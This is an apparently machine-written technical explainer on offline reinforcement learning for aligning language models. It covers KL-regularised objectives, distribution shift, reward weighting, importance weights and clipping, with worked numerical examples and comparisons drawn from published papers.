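# Offline reinforcement learning for aligning language models: the methods and what keeps them stable

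## Training a language model from a fixed log of responses

Offline reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a model on a fixed record of past outputs and the scores they earned. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly produces new outputs, and the training algorithm adjusts it based on the rewards they receive. Offline methods skip this trial and error and use only the evidence already in the record when training starts. For language models, the record is a log of prompts, responses and judgements of those responses, and the aim is a model that answers better than whatever produced the log.

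A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$, written $\pi(y|x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call such a distribution over actions a *policy*, so here the language model is the policy. The *reward* $r(x,y)$ is a single number that measures the quality of a response. It may come from a user who clicks thumbs up or down, from a reward model (a second network trained to predict human judgements), or from a program that checks a sum or runs code.

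Many logs contain comparisons instead of numbers. A *preference pair* consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the one that a rater preferred. To infer rewards from comparisons, most authors assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is $\sigma(r(x,a)-r(x,b))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Under this model, raters prefer the response with the higher reward 73% of the time if the rewards differ by one point, and 88% of the time if they differ by two. Adding ten to every reward for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference. Comparisons may not be easier to make than ratings, although people often assume they are. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) cites an experiment on machine translation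 in which raters agreed more on a five-point scale (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51) than on pairs (0.39).

Two other policies matter besides the one being trained. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the logged responses, which could be an earlier model, several models, or people. Its probabilities may be unknown. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen model that the trained policy should stay close to. It is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which it learned to copy good example responses. In some set-ups the reference policy also produced the logged responses, but the two policies generally differ when the log is a year of thumbs-up clicks from deployment.

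*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of training by where the data come from during the run. In *online* training, the current policy generates the samples that update it. In *off-policy* training, the samples come from other or older policies, but the current policy may keep adding new ones. In *offline* training, the dataset does not change until training ends. Many authors instead treat offline training as the extreme case of off-policy training, and older papers call it batch reinforcement learning.

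### Why anyone trains offline

Fresh samples are better than stale ones for many tasks. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that reinforcement learning for language models is now almost entirely online. They explain that a new sample requires only a pass through the model, whereas in robotics it requires a robot. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports a comparison in which online and nearly online training beat purely offline training by a wide margin.

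Training from a fixed log avoids sampling inside the training loop, which takes a lot of compute and is technically awkward, as Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*. Much of the useful data also exists already. Users leave thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in far greater numbers than paid raters could produce comparisons. A company whose staff answer customers by chat has a record of those conversations, which Levine and colleagues give as a natural source of data for a dialogue system meant to take over part of the work.

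The third reason, which seems the strongest, is that developers often cannot get rewards for new responses. A program that checks arithmetic can score a million new answers overnight, but a user who rated one translation will not come back months later to rate forty alternatives. Kreutzer and colleagues make this point about deployed systems, where a user judges only the one output shown. They also consider it too risky to update a live system directly on user feedback, since some of it is hostile or wrong; their example is Tay, a chatbot that users corrupted. Storing the feedback and training later gives the developers time to clean it.

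A reward model can rate new responses when no user is available. But it is trained on the same log, and much of what follows is about the errors it makes on text outside that log.

### The whole response as one action, or each token as an action

Reinforcement learning needs a definition of an action, and text generation allows two.

The simpler choice is to treat the whole response as one action. Given a prompt, the policy generates a response $y$ and receives one reward, and the episode ends. This makes the problem a *contextual bandit*, with the prompt as the context. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) sets up the alignment problem this way, as do most methods for preference pairs. In this framing, the *advantage* of a response is its reward minus a baseline, usually the expected reward for that prompt.

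The other choice treats each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each action appends its token to the state. The policy is the only source of randomness. The reward is usually zero until the last token, when it equals the score of the whole response. The value $V(s)$ is the expected total reward from the prefix $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same expectation given that the next token is $a$. The difference $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is the advantage of that token. These token-level values make credit assignment possible, which means working out which parts of a response raised or lowered the reward.

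In practice people mix the two views. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) note in *From r to Q* that the standard pipeline, oddly, learns its reward as if the response were a single action and then optimises token by token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that even under the token view, the reward scores the response as a whole. The log therefore doesn't contain token values, and a method always has to infer them.

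### The objective and its optimum

Nearly every method in this field aims at the same target, whatever data it uses. The policy should earn a high reward without moving far from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\right)$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over responses from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the response with the highest reward, which is a bad idea when the reward is an estimate.

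This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the reference policy with the probability of each response multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. If we define the *soft value* as $V^*(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$, the objective, which is expected reward minus the KL penalty from the reference policy, becomes $J(\pi)=V^*(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. This KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective and the soft value is the maximum.

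Taking logarithms of the solution gives an identity on which several offline methods rest:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}=V^*(x)\quad\text{for every response } y$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $y$, so at the optimum, reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio is the same for every response, good or bad, to which the reference policy gives some probability. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) stress in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that this equality depends on the KL penalty. Without the penalty, we can say only that no response earns more than the best one. The identity matters offline because a training algorithm can check it on any logged response, whoever or whatever wrote it.

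Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. Their rewards are 1, 0 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. The reference policy earns an expected reward of 0.9, so the advantages over that baseline are 0.1, −0.9 and 1.1. Multiplying each reference probability by $e^r$ gives 1.359, 0.3 and 1.478, which sum to 3.137. Dividing by this sum gives the optimal probabilities: 0.433 for A, 0.096 for B and 0.471 for C. The soft value is $\log 3.137$, or about 1.143. The identity gives this same value for all three responses; for A, the calculation is $1-\log(0.433/0.5)=1.143$.

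The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.38, up from 0.9, and a KL penalty of 0.23. It still produces the worthless response B about one time in ten. A smaller $\beta$ makes the policy greedier. At $\beta = 0.1$, C gets more than 99.9% of the probability. At $\beta = 10$, the policy barely moves from the reference.

The same calculation can be done token by token. Suppose A and B begin with the same token and C begins with another. The shared first token has a reference probability of 0.8, and after it A follows with probability 0.625 and B with 0.375. The soft value of that prefix is $\log(0.625\,e^1+0.375\,e^0)$, about 0.729, while the prefix of C is worth 2. These are the Q-values of the two first tokens, and combining them in the same way with weights 0.8 and 0.2 again gives 1.143 for the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of the identity for each token, in which $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$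 equals the token's reward plus the soft value after it minus the soft value before it. The definition of Q varies between papers. Rafailov and colleagues include the term $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in it, whereas Cao and colleagues leave it out, as this example does.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model by summing over all possible responses. Kreutzer and colleagues estimate that a translation system with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and outputs of 100 tokens has $30{,}000^{100}$ possible responses. Many of the differences among offline methods come from how they avoid computing this sum.

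### What happens to a response that the log lacks

If B is removed, the log contains A and C with their rewards but no evidence about B. This is common. When a log holds two independent draws from the reference policy, B is missing 49% of the time, even though its reference probability is 0.3.

An algorithm that optimises over all possible responses needs a score even for a response B that is not in the log. A value model, a network that estimates rewards, supplies this score by extrapolating from the responses it was trained on. If it estimates a reward of 4 when the true reward is 0, the formula for the optimal policy gives B too much probability.

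| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Optimal probability | Probability if B scores 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.433 | 0.071 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.852 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.471 | 0.077 |

The new policy gives B about 85% of the probability. The value model estimates that this policy earns 3.63, but under the true rewards it earns 0.22, far worse than the 0.9 that the reference policy earned before any training. Under the token view, the error also spreads to earlier tokens. The first token that A and B share now seems to be worth 3.10 instead of 0.73, so the policy picks it 92% of the time and usually rules out C at the first step.

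Online training would soon correct this mistake, because the policy would produce B, B would earn 0, and the estimate would fall. Offline training collects no new data, so the mistake remains. Liu's course notes, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason offline training is harder than off-policy training in general, where the same mistake occurs but new data can correct it.

This problem is called *distribution shift*. The value model is trained on one distribution of responses but has to score those of the improved policy, which follow another. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, because a policy has to do something the log does not show in order to improve on it. Optimisation makes the shift worse than chance alone would, because it favours responses whose scores are too high. An error in the other direction does little harm.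 If the value model had scored B at −4 instead of +4, the policy would have avoided a response worth avoiding anyway, and its true regularised score would have fallen only 0.09 below the optimum of 1.143, rather than 1.60 below it.

Distribution shift can also cause errors in long responses, even without a value model. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a known result about imitation. Suppose that every state in a log is labelled with the correct action, and that a policy trained on the log errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in similar states. Over $H$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow as $H^2\epsilon$ in the worst case, compared with $H\epsilon$ when the training states come from the policy's own behaviour. For 100 tokens and an error rate of one in a thousand, these expressions give 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes. The difference arises because one wrong token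 can produce a prefix unlike any in the log, where the low error rate no longer applies and later tokens may also be wrong.

How much of this trouble to expect depends on *coverage*, the extent to which the log contains the responses a given policy would produce. Coverage depends on the policy as well as the log, so the log without B covers a policy that alternates between A and C but not one that mostly writes B. Theorists distinguish between covering every policy that training might reach and covering one good policy, which is a much weaker and more realistic requirement. Even the weaker requirement is difficult to meet with logs from deployed systems. Kreutzer and colleagues observe that these systems tend to show users only the most likely output, so the log may hold just one response per prompt and no deliberate exploration.

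The KL penalty does not necessarily prevent this kind of overfitting. The example included a KL penalty with $\beta=1$, but the penalty measures distance from the reference policy, which already gives B a reasonable probability. Raising $\beta$ to 4 still leaves B with 46% of the probability, more than it started with. It also lowers the expected reward when the scores are right, from 1.38 to 1.02. Huang and colleagues reach the same conclusion in theory, finding the KL penalty too weak to prevent such overfitting.

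The standard approach in offline reinforcement learning is *pessimism*, which values responses missing from the log at the low end of what the data allow. If rewards never fall below 0 and nothing else is known about B, a pessimistic method scores B at 0. That happens to be correct here, and the policy's probabilities return to 0.433, 0.096 and 0.471. Pessimism is a deliberate bias, justified by the asymmetry between the two errors.

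The same example shows how this bias can also do harm. Suppose that C, the best response, is the one missing from the log. Giving C a score of 0 cuts its probability from 0.2 to about 0.11, and the expected reward rises from 0.9 to only 0.95, when it could have reached 1.38. No method can reliably find a good response that the log gives no hint of, but a pessimistic method actively makes that response less likely. Liu warns that too much conservatism reduces a method to a more complicated form of imitation.

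*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides the main cautious methods into those that keep the policy close to the behaviour policy and those that optimise a learned lower bound on the value. Importance weighting reweights each logged response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the behaviour policy. This corrects for the difference between the two policies but provides no evidence about responses missing from the log. The most cautious method is to train the policy to copy the log, without scoring any unlogged responses. This largely avoids distribution shift, as *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but a policy that copies every response often ends up no better than the behaviour policy.

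## Imitating the better responses: filtering and reward weighting

The cheapest way to improve on plain copying of the log is to keep the supervised training but let better responses count for more. Training then maximises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{log}} w(x,y)\,\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and the weight $w$ is never negative. *Filtered fine-tuning* gives weight 1 to responses whose reward exceeds a threshold and 0 to the rest. *Reward-weighted regression* uses the reward, either raw or as $e^{r/\beta}$. *Advantage-weighted regression* uses $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\beta$ acts as a temperature. None of these methods needs a score for a response outside the log.

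With a large log and a flexible enough model, training gives each response a probability proportional to its behaviour-policy probability times its weight. If the reference policy generated the log, the three responses in the earlier example end up with the following probabilities.

| Weight | A (reward 1) | B (reward 0) | C (reward 2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everything | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.90 |
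| 1 if the reward is above 0.9, else 0 | 0.714 | 0 | 0.286 | 1.29 |
| the raw reward | 0.556 | 0 | 0.444 | 1.44 |
| $e^{A/\beta}$, $\beta=1$ | 0.433 | 0.096 | 0.471 | 1.38 |
| $e^{A/\beta}$, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| the same, capped at 20 | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.746 | 1.75 |

Weighting by raw reward works well here only because the worst response happens to earn exactly 0. If every reward were ten points higher, the weights would be 11, 10 and 12, and the expected reward would be only about 0.04 higher than with plain copying. This problem arises in practice because rewards inferred from comparisons have no natural zero. Exponential weights avoid it because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies all of that prompt's weights by the same factor.

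Raw reward weighting can be justified as reinforcement learning. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, prove that for non-negative rewards the weighted objective, plus a constant, is a lower bound on the policy's expected reward. The proof replaces $u$, the ratio of the new policy's probability to the behaviour policy's, with $1+\log u$, which equals $u$ at $u=1$ and is smaller everywhere else. At $u=10$ it is only about 3.3, so the bound undervalues large moves away from the behaviour policy. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the same kind of bound for filtered successes and notes that it loosens in the same way.

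In 2025, Qin and Springenberg proposed tightening the bound by multiplying each term by the ratio of current to reference probability. This reintroduces a ratio that can become extremely large. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests their method as a baseline and clips the ratio with settings of 0.2 and 1.8.

### Where the exponential weight comes from

The exponential weight follows from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ of the KL-penalised objective. The model cannot represent every distribution, so the aim is to find the representable policy closest to $\pi^*$, which is called projecting $\pi^*$ onto the policy class. Measuring closeness by the divergence from $\pi^*$ to the model gives

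$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log\pi^*(y|x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

The first term does not depend on $\theta$, so minimising the divergence means maximising the expected log-probability of responses from $\pi^*$. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$, but it equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, and substituting this turns the expectation into one over the reference policy:

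$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

This is supervised fine-tuning on the reference policy's responses with weights $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$. Its divergence runs in the opposite direction from the original objective's. Both divergences are smallest at $\pi^*$ if the model can represent it. If it cannot, this fine-tuning pushes the model to cover everything $\pi^*$ produces, including mediocre responses, whereas the original objective can lead it to concentrate on a few good ones.

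*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) replaces the reference policy with the behaviour policy, subtracts a learned baseline from the reward, and drops $Z$. The first change matters most for language models because the regression now keeps the policy close to the logged responses. If other models or people wrote those responses, the policy moves towards their style, however close it started to the reference policy.

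The baseline doesn't affect the relative weights of responses to the same prompt, but it does affect how much each prompt counts. Without it, at $\beta=1$, a prompt whose rewards are all ten points higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, perhaps only because it is an easy question. Removing the baseline noticeably hurt performance in Peng and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots.

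### Temperature, cap and normalisation

Suppose a batch holds ten responses in the reference proportions, with five copies of A, three of B and two of C. At $\beta=1$ the weights are 1.11 for A, 0.41 for B and 3.00 for C, and the two copies of C make up 47% of the total weight. At $\beta=0.1$ the weights are 2.7, 0.0001 and 59,874, and C makes up 99.99% of the total. If C's score comes from a reward model's mistake, the policy learns the mistake and almost nothing else. The updates also become larger, so a learning rate that suits weights near 1 is far too large for weights near 60,000.

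Peng and colleagues found that such weights occasionally made gradients explode, so they capped them at 20, with a temperature of 0.05. At that temperature, every action with an advantage above 0.15 gets the maximum weight, so the method no longer distinguishes a good action from an excellent one. The cap also changes the policy that training aims for. In the example, a cap of 20 at $\beta=0.1$ leaves a quarter of the probability on A.

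Another option is to normalise the weights. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) divides each exponential weight by the sum over all sampled responses to the same prompt, so the weights for each prompt add up to one. This fixes their scale, but one response can still take most of the weight. With one copy each of A, B and C, C's share is 67% at a temperature of 1 and more than 99.99% at 0.1. Only a higher temperature or a cap spreads the weight out again.

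Filtering needs a threshold instead of a temperature or a cap, and it treats everything above the threshold as equally good. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that this throws away information. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simulated three-step conversations about exam questions and similar tasks, once weighting conversations by their raw rewards and once using only the most rewarding conversations. When the prompt asked for explicit reasoning, weighting reached 79% accuracy on the science questions of ARC, compared with 70% for filtering. Without that request, filtering was ahead, 80% to 77%. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, both scored about 65% with reasoning. The standard errors are about three points, so this is weak evidence for weighting over filtering.

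### What positive weights guarantee and what they lose

The log-probability of a response is never above zero, so with positive weights the loss $-w\log\pi_\theta$ is never below zero. With a negative weight, the loss falls without limit as the probability of the response approaches zero. An optimiser can keep lowering the loss long after the response has become extremely rare, and doing so changes parameters that the model also uses to produce good text.

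With positive weights, a bad response loses probability only when others gain it. This works if the log contains better responses to the same prompt. But suppose B is the only logged response to its prompt, as is common in logs from deployed systems. Its weight of 0.41 is small but positive, so training still raises its probability from 0.3 towards 1, and the low reward only slows the rise. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025), a paper on image generation, notes that exponential weights also keep every low-advantage sample as something to imitate. Filtering would drop B, so the policy would learn nothing about that prompt, including that B was a poor answer.

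*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes another drawback of removing bad examples. Doing so keeps the objective from diverging, but it also holds the policy close to the data, which limits how far it can improve before it needs new samples. Experiments on control tasks are consistent with this. Given a fixed log of a million steps, advantage-weighted regression matched or beat the policy that produced the log. In *SMAC* (2026), continuing training on fresh data with the same regression was stable but generally reached lower rewards than the alternatives.

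Several methods also train against poor responses. The distillation paper adds a separate term that lowers the probability of wrong answers, and has to clamp probabilities and clip gradients to keep that term stable. Mukherjee and colleagues subtract the mean reward for each prompt and divide by the standard deviation. This gives below-average conversations negative weights, so the method's lower bound no longer holds.

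### Filtering, weighting and conditioning compared with PPO

A third way to use bad responses is to label them. *Reward-conditioned training* adds each response's score to its prompt and trains on the whole log with equal weights, so the model can learn from bad responses without negative weights. It learns what responses with a score of −2 look like as well as those with a score of 2. At test time, a high score is added to the user's prompt to elicit a good response.

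Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, compared all three methods with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard online algorithm. The result is now mainly of historical interest. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model and trained a reward model on public comparisons. They used the reward model to score about 100,000 responses from the fine-tuning and comparison datasets, and standardised the scores. For filtering, they kept responses scoring above 0; for weighting, they set $\beta=5$ in the exponential weights; and for conditioning, they asked the model for a response with a score of 5.0. GPT-4 then rated answers to 160 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10.

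| Method | GPT-4 score | A100 GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.45 | not given |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Exponential reward weights | 5.62 | 64 |
| Reward conditioning | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

Human reviewers also rated conditioning on par with PPO and ranked reward weighting last, although they placed filtering above plain fine-tuning. They judged richness, clarity and friendliness, but not truthfulness.

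The poor result for reward weighting is weak evidence against the method. Most standardised scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, which at a temperature of $\beta=5$ gives weights between 0.61 and 1.65. The model was therefore trained to imitate nearly everything in the log, which came partly from comparison data that pair each good response with a worse one. A lower temperature might have changed the ranking.

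Conditioning has its own weakness, which is that it can require the model to extrapolate. Conditioning on a score of 5.0 worked here, even though nearly all the data scored lower. When conditioned on −5.0, the same model answered a question about time management with a garbled request for Python code. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not deal with out-of-distribution problems. They also say that their PPO system was not fully optimised, so the elevenfold gap in computing time is probably an overestimate.

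### A variational method that claims to need no clip

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, return to the exponential weight and keep the normaliser that Peng and colleagues dropped. They claim that their method, VAR, needs neither clipping nor negative weights. The claim about negative weights is true by construction, since $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ is always positive.

The first half is true in a narrow sense. It refers to the clip that PPO and the offline method A-LoL apply to the ratio between the current policy and an older one, and VAR has no such ratio. But VAR's weight is the same exponential that Peng and colleagues had to cap, so the normaliser has to keep it within bounds.

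VAR estimates the normaliser from a small batch of $B=8$ prompts and their responses:

$$\hat Z(x_i)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j|x_i)\,e^{r(x_i,y_j)/\beta}$$

Seven of the eight responses answer other prompts. Du and colleagues justify using them by assuming that the batch is spread uniformly over all possible responses. This assumption fails because the batch contains only fluent answers to eight different questions. Even if it held, estimating the sum would require multiplying the batch average by the number of possible responses.

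The formula does limit the weight, though. The sum includes the prompt's own response, and every term is positive, so

$$\frac{e^{r(x_i,y_i)/\beta}}{\hat Z(x_i)}\le\frac{B}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x_i)}$$

whatever the reward. The normaliser is a cap under another name. It also has an odd side effect. An answer to a different question has a tiny probability under the reference policy, so the prompt's own response dominates the sum, and its reward then cancels from the weight almost entirely. What remains favours responses that the reference policy finds improbable. Taken literally, a response of 100 tokens with probability 0.5 each would get a weight of about $10^{31}$. No training run could survive that, so the code presumably uses something milder, such as the average probability per token. With an average of 0.5 the bound is 16, close to Peng and colleagues' cap of 20.

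The ablations suggest that the exact normaliser matters little. Across four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 68.42 when Du and colleagues estimated the normaliser from the batch, and 68.32 when they sampled eight responses per prompt from the reference model, as the derivation requires. With a batch of two, the average was still 67.49.

VAR's results are nonetheless good. On the same benchmarks, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs, averaged 57.44, A-LoL 62.40 and the untrained model 61.80. However, VAR's score on school mathematics fell from 86 to 74. In a separate test of helpfulness and harmlessness on Qwen2.5-3B, VAR scored 67.25 against 68.23 for the online method GRPO, and took 42 minutes per epoch instead of nearly three hours. That test used the same reward model for the training weights and the final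 scores, but GPT-4 as judge also preferred VAR to DPO in most comparisons.

Whether the weighting produced these gains is less clear. For the benchmark runs, Du and colleagues first picked the best-scored of four responses to each of 10,000 prompts, so VAR trained on filtered data with one response per prompt. The weights could only make some prompts count more than others. The benchmark table does not include the obvious control, plain fine-tuning on the same responses.

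The exponential weights also depend heavily on the reward model. Du and colleagues avoided one popular training set because its rejected responses often scored higher than the preferred ones. In one of their examples, a rambling answer about fuel tanks scores 60.75 and a short, accurate one scores 31.69. If a log contained both, the rambling answer's exact weight at $\beta=1$ would be about four trillion times that of the accurate one.

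## Importance weights and why they explode

Reward-weighted imitation keeps the policy close to the logged responses. Raising the policy's own expected reward is a different task, because that reward depends on what the current policy would write, while the log contains responses from the behaviour policy. Importance weights correct for this difference, in theory exactly.

Leave out the KL penalty for now. The expected reward for a prompt is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,r(x,y)$. Because $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, its gradient is the average of $r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by the behaviour policy's probability $\mu(y|x)$ turns this into an average over logged responses:

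$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[w(y)\,A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right],\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for token $t$, and $T$ is the length of the response. The advantage $A$ can replace the reward because any constant times $w\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero. The derivation holds only if $\mu$ gives nonzero probability to every response that $\pi_\theta$ can produce.

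In the three-response example, suppose the reference policy generated the logged responses and training has reached the optimal policy for $\beta=1$. The weights are 0.87 for A, 0.32 for B and 2.36 for C. Averaging weight times reward over the log gives 1.38, the true expected reward of the new policy, although the logged responses have an average reward of only 0.9.

### How fast the variance grows

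The importance weight $w$ can explode because it is the product of the ratios $\rho_t$ for all $T$ tokens. Suppose that each $\log\rho_t$ is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, roughly the change when a token's probability goes from 0.50 to 0.55. Its mean must be −0.005 for each ratio to average 1. Then $w$ also averages 1, $w^2$ averages $e^{0.01T}$, and the variance of the weight is $e^{0.01T}-1$.

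Statisticians often measure the damage by the *effective sample size*, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. For a batch of $B$ responses, it equals $B$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single response has all the weight. In a large sample, the effective sample size is $e^{-0.01T}$ times the actual size.

| Tokens | Median weight | Variance of the weight | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
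| 100 | 0.61 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.08 | 147 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 22,000 | 0.005% |

For responses of 1,000 tokens, half of the total weight belongs to those with weights above 148, and only about one response in 1,300 has such a weight. Two out of three batches of 512 responses contain none, so their gradients are usually far too small. When a batch does contain one, that response determines almost all of the gradient.

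Real log-ratios are not independent, and they are not normally distributed because most token probabilities barely change while a few change a lot. Still, the calculation shows that the squared drift per token times the response length is what matters. Halving the drift therefore allows responses four times as long. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, observed this in *asynchronous* training, where one set of machines generates responses while another updates the policy, so the responses are always somewhat out of date. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with responses up to ten updates old. The effective sample size fell first, then the policy moved abruptly away from the one that had generated the data, and accuracy dropped, even though they had capped the weights. In another run, also with capped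 weights, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on arithmetic puzzles fell to nearly zero within about 50 steps.

### Bounding the weight

The usual remedy is truncation, which replaces $w$ with $\min(w,c)$. In the normal model at 1,000 tokens, a cap of 8 cuts the variance from 22,000 to about 1.2. It also removes 72% of the total weight, compared with 41% at 500 tokens and 2% at 100. All of the removed weight comes from the responses that the current policy favours most relative to the behaviour policy. In the three-response example, a cap of 1 lowers the estimated reward of the optimal policy from 1.38 to 0.83. This is below the behaviour policy's 0.9, so the optimal policy wrongly appears to be worse.

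A lower bound has the opposite bias, giving extra weight to responses that the current policy has almost stopped producing. With a floor of 0.8, B counts two and a half times as much as it should. If such a response is bad, training keeps lowering a probability that is already low. This is a common cause of collapse and the reason some methods truncate only the weights of bad responses.

Symmetric clipping applies both bounds, typically 0.8 and 1.2, so it has both biases. It was designed for ratios close to 1. If we apply it to whole responses of 1,000 tokens in the normal model, 93% get a weight of 0.8 and 5% get 1.2, so little of the correction remains.

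Masking goes further than truncation by discarding any response whose weight exceeds the bound. When Huang and colleagues masked whole responses at a lag of 12 updates, they sometimes discarded nearly the entire batch.

Self-normalisation divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. This introduces a bias that shrinks as the batch grows, but it prevents the estimate from exceeding the highest logged reward. Suppose the log holds only response A for some prompt, with a reward of 1 and a behaviour probability of 0.5. The plain estimate of the reward is then $2\pi_\theta(A)$, which reaches 2 when the policy always writes A, twice A's actual reward. Self-normalising gives the correct value of 1, but it gives 1 for every other policy too, so that prompt no longer provides any signal. Dividing by the sum also leaves the effective sample size unchanged, because a response with 99%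 of the total weight still has 99%.

### Clipping the objective is not the same as capping the weight

PPO, the standard online algorithm in the earlier comparison, also clips, but the effect on learning is different. For each token it maximises

$$\min\left(\rho_t A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

If $\epsilon=0.2$ and a token with an advantage of 1 has a ratio of 1.5, the clipped objective equals 1.2 and stays there if the ratio rises further. Its gradient is therefore zero, and the token doesn't contribute to the update. CISPO, a more recent method, instead caps the ratio, treats the capped value as a constant and multiplies it by $A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. With the same cap of 1.2, the token still contributes a gradient in the same direction, with a weight of 1.2 instead of 1.5.

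PPO's clip also depends on the sign of the advantage. If the advantage is −1 and the ratio is 1.5, PPO applies the full weight of 1.5, because the update would bring the ratio back towards 1. If the ratio is 0.5, the weight is zero.

The difference hardly matters with fresh samples, because few ratios leave the interval, but it matters a lot with stale ones. *BAPO* (2025) reports experiments with GRPO, which applies PPO's clip and takes its baseline from several responses to the same prompt. As the data got older, the clip removed more tokens, training became less stable, and the policy's outputs lost variety faster. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports that widening the interval from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored strong early learning on stale data, because the narrow clip had blocked a useful signal in the old responses. Training with the wider interval still collapsed later, which the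 paper traces to tokens with low ratios and negative advantages that the narrow clip would have removed.

### Token, prefix and whole-response ratios

PPO, GRPO and CISPO avoid the long product by weighting each token with its own ratio $\rho_t$. In the normal model, the variance of that weight is 0.01 at any length. However, this weight does not account for how likely the current policy is to reach that token.

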